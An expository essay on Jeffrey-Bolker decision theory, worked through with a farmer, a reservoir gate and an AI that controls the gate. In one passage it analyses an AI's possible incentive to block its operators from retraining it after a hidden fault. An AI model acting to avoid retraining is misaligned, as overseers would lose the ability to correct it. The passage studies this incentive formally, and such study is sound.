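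The desirability of a proposition p is the value the agent expects if p is true. To calculate it, we split p into ways it could be true, p₁, p₂ and so on, exactly one of which must hold if p does:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p)

Here P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p. Suppose the farmer doesn't know how the operators will set the gate, but thinks they are more likely to open it if heavy rain is coming. She gives the four combinations these probabilities and the same values as before:

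| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Gate open, heavy rain | 0.3 | 6 |
| Gate open, light rain | 0.1 | 4 |
| Gate closed, heavy rain | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gate closed, light rain | 0.4 | 10 |

Her fields stay dry unless the gate is closed in heavy rain, so "the fields stay dry" has probability 0.8. If we split this proposition by the weather, the part with heavy rain has desirability 6 and the part with light rain has (0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 10) / 0.5 = 8.8. Given that the fields stay dry, heavy rain has probability 0.375 and light rain 0.625, so the desirability of dry fields is 0.375 × 6 + 0.625 × 8.8 = 7.75. If we split it by the position of the gate instead, the part with an open gate has desirability 5.5 and the part with a closed gate has 10. Each has probability 0.5 given dry fields, so the desirability is again 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.75.

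Joyce calls this property *partition invariance* and argues that every theory of rational choice needs it, but Savage's formula lacks it. Suppose the 0 for flooded fields is an average over two cases: a flood is worth 2 if the farmer's insurer pays and −6 if the insurer goes bankrupt. Heavy rain is equally likely to be a moderate or a severe storm. The insurer has a 95% chance of paying after a moderate storm but only 55% after a severe one, when claims arrive from the whole region. A flood is therefore worth 1.6 in a moderate storm and −1.6 in a severe storm.

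Suppose one barrier fails only in moderate storms and another fails only in severe storms. In a Savage model with the outcomes "flooded" and "dry", the barriers are equally good, because "flooded" has the same utility in every state. Once the model includes the insurer, the barrier that fails in moderate storms is better. In Jeffrey's framework, the simpler model has to give the same answer as the detailed one, because "flooded in a severe storm" must already have the value −1.6. Someone still has to work out that number, but the formula determines what it should be. Savage's formula is sure to be correct only if the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about, and Joyce points out that they don't in the decisions people actually face.

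### The axioms

Bolker's theorem derives probabilities and desirabilities from a ranking that satisfies four conditions.

**Ordering.** As in Savage's P1, the ranking is complete and transitive. A traveler, for example, must be able to compare the news that her train is late with any other news, such as a neighbor's promotion.

**Continuity.** If a series of propositions approaches a limit, a strict preference that holds at the limit also holds for every proposition far enough along the series. Suppose a homeowner would rather learn that her boiler will break down at some point than that she has to pay a $500 fine. She might prefer the fine to a breakdown within a year. But for some large enough number of years, she must prefer a breakdown within that time to the fine.

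**Averaging.** If p and q can't both be true and the agent prefers p to q, then "p or q" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between p and q, "p or q" is as good as either. Someone who would rather have a friend visit on Saturday than on Sunday should be happier to hear "Saturday" than "Saturday or Sunday", and happier to hear "Saturday or Sunday" than "Sunday". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a proposition should not be better or worse than all the ways it could come true.

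Broome points out that averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's *independence* axiom. Independence implies that a lottery between two options ranks between them whatever its probabilities, and it implies a good deal more. Averaging applies only to the probabilities that p and q already have.

**Impartiality.** This axiom concerns a test for whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose a host expects one of her friends to drop in, but doesn't know which. She would be equally glad to see Ana or Ben, and gladder to see Carla. If she thinks Ana is more likely to come than Ben, "Ana or Carla" is worse news than "Ben or Carla", because it leaves a smaller chance that the visitor is Carla. For example, if visits from Ana, Ben and Carla have desirabilities 5, 5 and 9 and probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, "Ana or Carla" has desirability 6 and "Ben or Carla" has 7. If the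 host is indifferent between the two, she must think Ana and Ben equally likely to come. Impartiality requires the result to be the same whichever third friend we use, as long as the host does not like that friend just as much as Ana and Ben.

Jeffrey admitted that this axiom is less appealing than averaging. "The axiom is there because we need it," he wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He justified it by the plausibility of the result he wanted to derive. The explanation of the test is also circular, because it assumes that the desirability of "Ana or Carla" is an average weighted by probability, which the theorem is supposed to establish.

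Broome agrees that this is unsatisfactory, but replies that Savage's P4 has the same problem. Savage's bets test probability only because the value of a bet is a weighted average of the values of its results, which the theorem is also meant to establish. However, Savage's test works for any two events, while the host's test works only for propositions she likes equally. The farmer can't apply the host's test directly to heavy and light rain, because their desirabilities are 3.6 and 8.8.

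### Bolker's existence theorem

The theorem also makes two assumptions about the algebra. It must be *atomless*, which means that every possible proposition in it can be split into two possible propositions. It must also be complete, in the sense that it contains the "or" of any set of mutually incompatible members, even an infinite set. If the agent's ranking of such an algebra, without the impossible proposition, satisfies the four axioms, there are two measures P and V such that the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when

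V(A) / P(A) ≥ V(B) / P(B)

A *measure* gives "A or B" the sum of its values for A and B whenever A and B are incompatible. The measure P is a probability, and the measure V is probability times desirability, so dividing V by P gives desirability. V can be negative.

In the farmer's table, V is 1.8, 0.4, 0 and 4. To find the desirability of dry fields, we add V for the three rows in which the fields stay dry, which gives 6.2, and divide by their total probability, 0.8. The result is 7.75, as before. This explains partition invariance, because the totals do not depend on how we group the rows.

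Bolker published the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). He also proved that the same preferences usually fit many different pairs of probability and desirability functions, as a later section explains.

Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honor, distinguishes what averaging implies from what impartiality adds. For any level x, the quantity xP(A) − V(A) increases with x and equals zero when x is the desirability of A. Every ranking that satisfies averaging has some function like this, which increases with x and is additive over incompatible propositions. Impartiality adds only that the function has the simple form xP(A) − V(A). Bolker calls the impartiality axiom a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary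 gambles" and compares it to the parallel postulate in geometry.

Suppose the host hates disappointment. Impartiality rules out her ranking, though it satisfies the other three axioms. She values a proposition at the level where the gains above that level equal twice the shortfalls below it, with both weighted by probability. Ana's visit has probability 0.2 and is worth 5. Ben has a 0.2 probability of coming in a good mood, which is worth 8, and a 0.1 probability of coming in a bad mood, which is worth 2. By her rule, a visit from Ben is also worth 5.

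If the third friend is Carla, who is worth 9 and has probability 0.1, "Ana or Carla" and "Ben or Carla" are both worth 5.8, so the test implies that Ana and Ben are equally likely to come. If the third friend is Dev, who is worth 1 and also has probability 0.1, "Ana or Dev" is worth 3 and "Ben or Dev" about 3.7, so the test implies that Ana and Ben are not equally likely to come.

The same rule produces the choices in Allais's problem. If each dollar is equally valuable, the host prefers a certain $2,400 to the gamble, which is worth about $2,385 to her. When tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under both options, she switches to the one with a chance of $2,500, because it is worth about $494 to her and the other about $492. In this case, impartiality is the axiom that excludes such choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that averaging does not directly conflict with them.

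### Why there are no final outcomes

Savage uses one function to value outcomes and another to value acts. Jeffrey uses a single function, desirability, for propositions about acts, weather and floods alike. The outcome space is therefore the whole algebra of propositions except the impossible one, and no level of it is more basic than the others.

Broome infers from atomlessness that no proposition can serve as an outcome whose value is independent of beliefs. However detailed a proposition is, it could be true in more than one way, and its desirability depends on how probable each way is. If the farmer comes to think the insurer has only a 50% chance of paying after heavy rain, the desirability of a flood falls from 0 to −2, and that of heavy rain falls from 3.6 to 2.8. Under Jeffrey's formula, these numbers change with her beliefs, so nobody has to notice that the flood's earlier value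 is out of date.

Jeffrey's framework allows for an agent to whom nothing matters beyond some level of detail, but it doesn't require a designer to find that level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends atomlessness in the same way as Savage's P6, by splitting any way a proposition could be true according to how some coin would land, but the agent need not care about the coin. An AI that cares only about how many tonnes of grain the farmers harvest would give every part of "the harvest is 900 tonnes" the same desirability, and new information about the insurer would not change that number.

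Broome considers complete possible worlds as candidates for outcomes, and these would provide such a level. But Bolker's axioms exclude them from the ranking, because a proposition true in only one world can't be split.

For example, suppose tonight's rainfall is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 millimetres, and a function f gives the value of each exact amount. The desirability of "between 20 and 30 millimetres" is the average of f over that range. "Exactly 25 millimetres" has probability zero, so it is not in the ranking, and changing f only at that point does not change any proposition's desirability. A designer can therefore start with values for individual worlds and derive a Jeffrey-Bolker ranking from them, but the ranking does not fix the value of any single world. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues against defining utility over worlds at all, and a later section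 examines his argument.

### Keeping the agent's actual probabilities

Savage combines outcomes by assigning them to states, while Jeffrey combines propositions with "or", and each proposition keeps the probability it already had. Jeffrey's agent therefore never has to rank the impossible acts that Savage's agent must rank. For example, "light rain, and heavy rain floods the crops" is the impossible proposition, which is not in Jeffrey's ranking.

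Jeffrey's framework also excludes Broome's gamble, in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Suppose fine weather has probability 0.8 and is worth 10, while wet weather is worth 0. In Savage's framework, the act "fine if heads, wet if tails" is worth 5. The closest proposition in Jeffrey's framework is "heads and fine, or tails and wet". Someone who learns that this is true knows the coin and the weather will match, but has no reason to change the forecast, so the proposition's desirability is 0.4 × 10 / 0.5 = 8. The agent does not have to imagine that the coin controls the weather, which, according to Broome, Jeffrey considered the main advantage of the theory.

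This also allows utilities without an upper or lower limit. In theories that let an agent attach any probability to any outcome, unlimited utilities allow a gamble with infinite value, as in the St. Petersburg game, where ever larger prizes have ever smaller probabilities. Jeffrey's agent can't choose the probabilities, so an objective proportional to the total harvest of all future years can fit the theory, as long as the agent's beliefs make the expected total finite. Joyce nevertheless thinks there are compelling reasons, including a version of the St. Petersburg game, why an agent should not have such preferences.

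Jeffrey's theory has no sure-thing principle. Suppose closing the gate saves a little water whether or not the reservoir spills over. If it spills, an open gate is worth 0 and a closed gate 1; if it does not, they are worth 9 and 10. Someone reasoning like Savage's businessman would close the gate, since that is better in either case. But if the chance of a spill is 10% with the gate open and 70% with it closed, Jeffrey's formula gives 8.1 for opening and 3.7 for closing. Savage has to exclude "the reservoir spills over" as a state, whereas Jeffrey can leave the problem as the agent sees it. However, the formula would give the same answer if opening the gate were only evidence that there would be no spill and did nothing to prevent one. The next section discusses this case.

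Averaging also excludes propositions with probability zero. If q has probability zero, "p or q" is as good as p, but the axiom requires "p or q" to rank strictly between p and q whenever the agent prefers one to the other. Bolker's answer was that an agent can leave such propositions out of the algebra. Broome accepts this for one person, but notes that it becomes a substantive assumption when several people have to rank the same propositions. If a farmer is certain that the dam can't burst and a neighbor thinks there is a one in a million chance that it will, the farmer would leave "the dam bursts" out and the neighbor would have to rank it, so the theorem can't apply to both of them on the same algebra.

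Finally, the algebra must be infinite. The four rows of the farmer's table generate 16 propositions, or 15 without the impossible one. Adding a coin toss doubles the number of rows and gives her 255 propositions to rank, but no finite number of tosses makes the algebra atomless. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) treat the full algebra as a benchmark for an unbounded agent. Their bounded agent has only a coarse part of it, which it can refine by dividing an act into more specific ones. They also note that an agent with an atomless algebra may have only finitely many acts, because it can distinguish more possibilities than it can control. For example, the gate's AI has only two settings to choose from, however many kinds of flood it can describe.

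Like the impossible acts in Savage's theorem, the infinite algebra matters less if the designer writes down the probabilities and desirabilities directly, because Jeffrey's formula works on a finite table.

### Incomplete preferences

Bolker's theorem assumes complete preferences, which is demanding when there are infinitely many propositions to compare. Bradley (2017), in *Imprecise Bayesianism*, lists this among four idealizations of the standard theory: agents are consistent, believe every logical truth, are aware of every relevant possibility, and have a definite attitude to everything under consideration. Bradley wants to relax these assumptions to work out what rationality requires of agents who lack some of these attributes, not to describe how people really choose.

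In *Revising incomplete attitudes* (2009), Bradley represents an agent without settled opinions by a set of permissible probability and desirability functions, instead of one of each. Suppose the farmer is unsure how bad it is to waste water, and can say only that an open gate in light rain is worth between 4 and 9. The desirability of "the gate is open" is then between 5.5 and 6.75, while that of "the gate is closed" is about 6.67. Some of her permissible functions rank an open gate higher and others a closed one, so she has no settled preference between them. But they all rank dry fields above flooded ones, so that preference is settled.

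This lets us distinguish making up one's mind from changing it. If the farmer decides that an open gate in light rain is worth at most 8, then "the gate is open" is worth at most 6.5, and she now prefers a closed gate. She has ruled out some of the functions she used to allow, without reversing any earlier judgment. If she later has doubts, she can suspend her opinion by allowing those functions again.

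An agent may have to act before its permissible functions agree. It can either make up its mind first or use a decision rule designed for sets of functions. The Bradley book draft compares these two responses.

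## Propositions about the agent's own acts

The farmer below the reservoir assigns a probability of 0.4 to the gate being open, just as she assigns a probability to heavy rain. In Jeffrey's framework, the AI that controls the gate can also assign a probability to opening it. "I open the gate tonight" is a proposition in the AI's algebra like any other, with a probability and a desirability. In Savage's framework, only sets of states have probabilities, and acts are functions from states to outcomes, so the AI assigns no probabilities to its own acts.

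In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott (2017) shows that choosing different states would not help. A state has to be compatible with more than one act, or the agent would have nothing to choose between. Heavy rain can fall whether the gate is open or closed, so no combination of rain levels is equivalent to "I open the gate". Results that depend on the act have no probability either. The farmers want to know how likely a flood is overall, but the AI can only work out how likely it is if the AI opens the gate and how likely if it closes it.

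### Richness and austerity

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein treat an agent as part of the physical world and set two requirements for a model of the agent. *Richness* requires the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about itself. *Austerity* requires it to include only events the agent thinks are possible. They argue that Savage's framework fails richness because it leaves out propositions about the agent's own acts, and fails austerity because of its rectangular field assumption. An algebra of propositions can include "I will pick up the pen" and leave out anything the agent thinks impossible.

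Elliott adds that an algebra need not contain every proposition the agent has beliefs about. Bolker's axioms could hold for an algebra with propositions about rain and grain but none about the AI, so the designer still has to add them.

A commenter on the post replied that Savage's framework can be rich too, if we stretch the meaning of "state", "action" and "consequence". This is partly right. When the AI chooses tonight's setting, the state can include next week's setting, as long as tonight's choice doesn't affect it. But the state can't include tonight's setting, because then the AI would have only one setting to consider in each state.

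The same commenter suggested that Jeffrey and Bolker require more than Savage does, because their agent must rank a more structured and theory-laden set of things. Elliott has a related worry that a preference for light rain over heavy rain is a state of mind, whereas we can observe a preference between acts when someone chooses. Like the problem of Savage's impossible acts, this matters less when a designer writes the values down.

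Austerity also makes it harder to reason about what would have happened, because a strict version removes from the model anything the agent is certain won't happen. The reply in the discussion was that such reasoning is often about the future. Someone who picks the empty room and says "I should have entered the other one" may be learning which room to try next time. But this reply doesn't cover every case. If the gate's AI is certain that it will never jam its own gauge, "I jam the gauge" has no desirability, so the AI can't compare it with anything.

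Another commenter imagined an agent that wakes on several days with no memory of the earlier ones. Each day it looks for money in one of two envelopes, and the money's location depends on choices it has forgotten. The commenter argued that no probability for "today the money is in envelope 1" would lead it to bet sensibly. The reply was that richness only requires a model to include whatever probabilities the agent has, and that "today" first needs a precise meaning. Copies of an AI that start with no memory of each other have the same difficulty with "this copy".

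### Can an agent predict an act while choosing it?

Some philosophers think Savage was right to leave these probabilities out. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, rejects Jeffrey's framework because it includes them. Spohn argues that an agent chooses an act because of how good it expects the results to be, and that the probability that it will perform the act doesn't affect this expectation. Even Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of opening the gate uses the probability of heavy rain *given* that the gate is open, not the probability of opening it.

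Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a bet to argue against assigning probabilities to the acts an agent is choosing between. Suppose the AI prefers opening the gate to closing it, and someone offers it a ticket that pays a dollar if the gate opens. The AI can buy the ticket and open the gate, so it gains at any price below a dollar. If its probability of opening the gate is the highest price in dollars it would pay for the ticket, it must be certain that it will open the gate. Closing is then no longer a serious possibility, so the rule "choose the best act" has nothing to rule out. Levi grants that such probabilities need not be incoherent, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

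Elliott replies that a belief can exist without playing a role in the decision. In Savage's theory the utility of sunshine plays no role either, since nobody can choose the weather, yet people prefer sunshine to rain. He also points out that he habitually chooses drinks with caffeine. He is confident today that he will choose one tomorrow, and after choosing it he will be confident that he did. If Spohn is right, he has a probability for this choice before and after he makes it, but not while he is making it. The standard Bayesian rule for learning, which replaces each proposition's probability with its probability given the new evidence, can't produce such a gap.

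Spohn accepts that people can predict their later acts. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, the ban covers only the acts the agent is now choosing among, and uncertainty about a future act comes with uncertainty about the situation the agent will face. In an earlier example, he is unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter because he is unlikely to be in a situation where that would be best. This explains why predictions of later acts are harmless, but it doesn't remove the gap Elliott describes.

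In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek objects to Levi's argument that a rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally, and that a diner who is certain she will order red wine can still order white. He also imagines someone who knows that she is one of two agents but not which one. If she may not give probabilities to her own choices, she can't safely give them to either agent's. Under the same rule, an AI with many copies would have to stop predicting all of them.

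Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, goes further and argues that a person can be certain of a decision before making it. In her example, a woman pays neuroscientists to make sure she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 each morning. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, though she is still sure the scientists will change her mind, and at 7:30 she decides to walk. Hieronymi contrasts this with a patient whose genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness. The patient is uncertain but has nothing to decide, because no decision would change the chances.

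Part of the disagreement is over how to define probability. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the ban holds if we define probabilities by betting behavior, but fails under a trivial extension of that definition. In the gate example, the price of Levi's ticket measures what the AI can bring about, not how often it opens the gate. A designer can get that frequency from a log of past nights and store it, even if the AI never uses it to choose.

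However, complete certainty causes a problem in Jeffrey's framework, because propositions with probability zero are not in the ranking. The AI can still compare the two settings if it is 99.9% sure that it will open the gate, but not if it is completely sure.

### When an act is evidence

Suppose the gate was open more often during storms in the past. Heavy rain has probability 0.8 given that the gate is open and 0.3 given that it is closed, and the AI assigns probability 0.6 to opening the gate. The overall probability of heavy rain is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

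Spohn points out that we can also calculate in the other direction. Given the forecast of 0.6 and the two conditional probabilities, the probability of opening must be (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6. An agent that assigns no probability to its act therefore can't have a forecast for anything its act is evidence about. Spohn later answers that, from the agent's own point of view, an act is evidence only about its effects. The AI should then give heavy rain the same probability whatever it does.

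With the values from the earlier table, the two ways of evaluating the acts give opposite answers:

| | Open the gate | Close the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the probability of rain given the act | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Keeping the probability of heavy rain at 0.6 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The first row gives Jeffrey's desirabilities, which evidential decision theory uses to choose between acts. But closing the gate doesn't make the rain lighter. If the AI closed the gate every night, heavy rain would still fall on 60% of nights and the average result would be 4, compared with 5.2 if it opened the gate every night.

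Broome illustrates the problem with a *twin prisoners' dilemma*, in which two selfish people who think very much alike must each act nice or nasty without influencing the other. Each gets the following payoffs:

| | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| Act nice | 5 | 0 |
| Act nasty | 7 | 1 |

Acting nasty has the better outcome whatever the twin does. But if each twin thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will make the same choice, acting nice has desirability 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and acting nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Under Jeffrey's formula, acting nice has the higher desirability whenever the chance of a match is above 7/11, or about 64%. Broome, like most people who have considered the case, thinks acting nice is the wrong choice, because it is only a sign that the twin will do the same.

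He finds the same structure in ordinary economics. A selfish worker may take her own decision to join a union as evidence that many similar workers will join, although she would get the benefits without joining or paying dues. A government may take its own decision to expand the money supply as evidence that the public expected it to. Expansion leads to inflation if the public expected it, but raises employment if the public did not.

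Broome nevertheless defends Jeffrey's theory as a theory of value. A twin who learned that she was going to act nice would have good reason to be pleased, since her twin would probably act nice too. Similarly, "the gate is closed tonight" is good news for a farmer who knows the gate's history, because it suggests light rain. The 7 correctly measures how good that news is, even though it is a poor reason to close the gate. Broome thinks that causal decision theory cannot express this sense of "better".

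### Two ways to separate evidence from cause

The correlation between the gate and the rain must have some explanation. Suppose the AI receives storm warnings. It has usually followed them, and its exceptions had nothing to do with the rain. A log of 2,000 nights might look like this:

| | Nights | Nights with heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, gate open | 1,050 | 945 |
| Warning, gate closed | 200 | 180 |
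| No warning, gate open | 150 | 15 |
| No warning, gate closed | 600 | 60 |

As before, heavy rain fell on 80% of nights when the gate was open and 30% of nights when it was closed. But whether the gate was open or closed, heavy rain fell on 90% of nights with a warning and 10% of nights without one. Once the AI takes the warning into account, its act is therefore no further evidence about the rain. The evidential and causal rules now give the same values: after a warning, opening is worth 5.8 and closing 1, and without a warning, opening is worth 4.2 and closing 9.

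People may have similar evidence about themselves. Hájek mentions a slight inclination, or "tickle", that only the agent can detect, and suggests that an agent's own volition makes other evidence about its choice irrelevant. This reply works for an AI only if it has access to the inputs that influence its choice. A trained network may respond to a humidity reading that it doesn't use when it estimates the chance of rain, in which case the misleading correlation remains. The twins are a harder case, because even if each knows every fact that the other knows, she doesn't know what two people who reason this way will do until she finishes thinking.

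The other response is to change the rule and keep the framework. We can write the value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(s ‖ A) Des(A and s)

where P(s ‖ A) is the probability of s on the supposition that the agent does A. If supposing that the gate is open means *learning* that it is open, heavy rain has probability 0.8 and we get the evidential value, 5.6. If it means supposing that the AI *makes* it open, heavy rain keeps its probability of 0.6 and we get the causal value, 5.2.

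Joyce argues that causal decision theory can't be formulated adequately without Jeffrey's account of desire. He thinks Jeffrey was right about which beliefs and desires are rational but wrong about what to do given them. In the formula above, "the gate is open in light rain" can still come true in many ways, so its value is a Jeffrey desirability whichever rule the agent follows. Joyce has also generalized Bolker's theorem to values under a supposition, with evidential and causal decision theory as special cases. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, reaches a common foundation by adding conditional possibilities, such as "if I open the gate, the fields stay dry", to the things an agent ranks.

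The causal rule does need information that the ordinary probabilities and desirabilities don't contain, namely what the AI's acts can change.

### Objectives that mention the AI itself

Suppose the gate's AI has a 20% chance of a hidden fault. If there is a fault, the operators have a 50% chance of finding it, in which case they retrain the AI. A year is worth 8 without a fault, 2 with a fault that nobody finds, and 5 with a fault that leads to retraining. "The operators retrain me" then has desirability 5, while "the operators don't retrain me" has (0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.9, or about 7.3. Retraining is bad news because it means there was a fault, but it raises the value of a year with a fault from 2 to 5.

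If the designer turned those two numbers into rewards, the AI would have an incentive to avoid retraining. Jeffrey's formula gives no such incentive when we apply it to the act itself. If blocking is not evidence about the fault, "I block retraining" is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and leaving the operators alone is worth 7.1. Savage's framework gives the same two values if the states are "no fault", "a fault the operators would find" and "a fault the operators would miss". A later section discusses what the AI will value after retraining.

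An objective may also depend on the AI's later acts. Hieronymi mentions the familiar example of Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. Suppose the best plan for the gate is to keep the reservoir full tonight and open the gate before dawn. If the AI ranks whole plans, as Savage proposed, it may choose this one even if it usually fails to open the gate in time. In Jeffrey's framework, it can give "I open the gate before dawn" a probability that depends on what it does tonight, so it may release some water now.

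With copies, the choice of outcome space can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose two copies of the AI manage neighboring reservoirs and face the twins' payoffs, where acting nice means holding back water that would flood the other valley. If each copy values only its own valley, the evidential rule leads both to hold back, for a payoff of 5 each, and the causal rule leads both to release water, for 1 each. If each copy instead values the total for both valleys, its payoff is 10 if both hold back, 7 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Holding back then gives a higher payoff whatever the other copy does, so both rules lead each copy to hold back.

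## Why Jeffrey-Bolker preferences do not fix one probability and one utility

The two copies at the neighboring reservoirs came with probabilities and payoffs that we could look up. For a person, or a trained network that doesn't store these numbers, we may know only the agent's preferences and have to infer its beliefs and values from them. Savage's theorem gives a single probability once we decide which outcomes are worth the same in every state. Bolker's theorem usually gives a family of probabilities, each paired with its own desirabilities, and every pair fits the agent's ranking exactly.

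### Bolker's uniqueness theorem

As before, P is probability and V is probability times desirability. We can write U(A) for the desirability of a proposition A, so U(A) = V(A)/P(A), and T for the tautology, which is true in every world. Suppose P and V represent an agent's ranking of a complete atomless algebra. Bolker's uniqueness theorem, as Broome presents it, is that another probability P′ and another measure V′ represent the same ranking exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

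V′ = aV + bP

P′ = cV + dP

and three conditions hold:

- ad − bc > 0, which stops the ranking from turning upside down
- cV(T) + d = 1, which gives the tautology a probability of 1
- cV(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every A in the ranking, which keeps the new probabilities positive

Dividing the first equation by the second gives U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d), a *fractional linear transformation*. If c is 0, then d is 1, and the transformation changes only the zero and unit of utility, leaving the probabilities the same. Savage's theorem also allows this change. Nonzero values of c are possible only in Jeffrey's framework.

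The formulas become simpler if we give the tautology a desirability of 0 in both descriptions. Learning that it will either rain or not rain is no news at all, so on this scale good news is positive and bad news is negative. Since V(T) and V′(T) are both 0 and P(T) is 1, the first equation applied to T gives b = 0, and the second gives d = 1. Therefore

P′ = P(cU + 1)

U′ = aU/(cU + 1)

where a is positive and cU + 1 is positive for every proposition in the ranking. The difference between two of the new desirabilities is

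U′(A) − U′(B) = a(U(A) − U(B)) / ((cU(A) + 1)(cU(B) + 1))

Every factor here except U(A) − U(B) is positive, so A is better than B on the new scale exactly when it was better on the old one.

### Two descriptions of one farmer

Suppose a farmer cares only about whether her harvest is good (A), failed (B) or ordinary (C). The table shows one description of her preferences and a second description we get from the first with a = 1 and c = 0.5.

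| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good harvest | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 | 2/3 |
| B: failed harvest | 0.3 | −1 | 0.15 | −2 |
| C: ordinary harvest | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

According to P and U, she thinks a good harvest and a failed one are equally likely, and she finds a failure as bad as a good harvest is good. According to P′ and U′, she thinks a good harvest is three times as likely as a failure, but she also finds a failure three times as bad as a good harvest is good. These differences cancel, because in both descriptions probability times desirability is 0.3 for a good harvest and −0.3 for a failed one.

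Both descriptions rank every proposition in the same order. "A or C" is worth 0.43 under U and 0.35 under U′, which is between A and C in each case. "B or C" is worth −0.43 under U and −0.55 under U′, which is between C and B. "A or B" has the same value as C in both. But an ordinary harvest is more likely than a good one under P and less likely under P′. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out this kind of disagreement as the worst part of Bolker's result, because the ranking doesn't even determine which of two propositions the agent thinks more likely.

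The ranking does fix some probabilities. The probability of an ordinary harvest stays at 0.4 whatever c is, because cU + 1 equals 1 for anything as good as the tautology. If two propositions are equally desirable, changing c multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them is also fixed. This is why the host had to like Ana and Ben equally to test which of them was more likely to visit. For the farmer, c can be any number between −1 and 1, so her preferences allow any probability between 0 and 0.6 for a good harvest.

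### Propositions as arrows

We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin of a graph, with P as its horizontal coordinate and V as its vertical one. The arrow for a good harvest ends at (0.3, 0.3), the one for a failed harvest at (0.3, −0.3), and the one for an ordinary harvest at (0.4, 0). If A and B are incompatible, we find the arrow for "A or B" by adding their arrows end to end. Adding all three harvest arrows gives the arrow for the tautology, which ends at (1, 0).

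Desirability is the slope of an arrow, so the agent's ranking is the order of the arrows by angle. Stretching the graph vertically changes the unit of utility, and sliding each tip up or down in proportion to its horizontal coordinate changes the zero. Neither affects the order of the angles. We can also slide each tip sideways by c times its height. With c = 0.5, the good harvest moves to (0.45, 0.3) and the failed one to (0.15, −0.3). The ordinary harvest and the tautology have zero height, so they don't move.

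Writers on AI safety call this *Jeffrey-Bolker rotation*, because turning the whole graph and then resetting the zero and the units has the same effect. Any such turn preserves the order of the angles as long as every arrow still points to the right. An arrow that crossed the vertical axis would have a negative probability, which the third condition of the theorem rules out. The axes are therefore partly a matter of choice, and the ranking doesn't determine which direction counts as probability.

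### The same news, different acts

A rotation can also create or remove correlations between an agent's acts and the world. Suppose the AI opens the gate with probability 5/6, and heavy rain has probability 0.4 whether the gate is open or closed. With the original values of 6, 4, 0 and 10, the tautology is worth 5, so we subtract 5 from each value. The table shows the probabilities, in 300ths, and the values before and after the rotation with c = 0.1.

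| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open, heavy rain | 100/300 | 1 | 110/300 | 0.91 |
| Gate open, light rain | 150/300 | −1 | 135/300 | −1.11 |
| Gate closed, heavy rain | 20/300 | −5 | 10/300 | −10 |
| Gate closed, light rain | 30/300 | 5 | 45/300 | 3.33 |

Heavy rain still has an overall probability of 0.4 under P′. But its probability is now about 0.45 given an open gate and 0.18 given a closed one, so the AI's act has become evidence about the weather.

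Evidential decision theory favors closing the gate in both cases, since it uses only the preference ranking. Closing is worth 1 and opening −0.2 under P and U, and 0.91 and −0.20 under P′ and U′. Causal decision theory keeps the probability of heavy rain at 0.4 for both acts. With U, closing is again worth 1 and opening −0.2, so it favors closing. With U′, closing is worth −2 and opening about −0.3, so it favors opening. The AI's full preference ranking, together with the fact that the gate has no effect on the rain, therefore does not determine which act causal decision theory recommends.

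### Moving a utility into another world model

Suppose two designers have studied the farmer. One describes her by P and U, and the other by P′ and U′. Neither has made a mistake, and no further preference between propositions about the harvest would show that one of them is wrong. So if we want to help her by keeping her values and replacing her beliefs with better ones, her preferences do not determine whether to keep U or U′.

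The two descriptions will still rank propositions the same way after both are updated on a proposition E, because the desirability of A after learning E is the old desirability of "A and E", and the two descriptions already ranked all such propositions the same way.

The two designers also agree after each updates their own probabilities on uncertain evidence. Suppose a soil test gives a result with probability 0.8 if the harvest will be good, 0.4 if it will fail and 0.6 if it will be ordinary. Each designer multiplies their three probabilities by these numbers and rescales them to add up to 1. P becomes 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while P′ becomes about 0.55, 0.09 and 0.36. "A or B" is now worth 0.33 to one designer and 0.29 to the other, and C is still worth 0 to both. "A or B" and C were equally good before the test, but both designers now conclude that the farmer should prefer "A or B".

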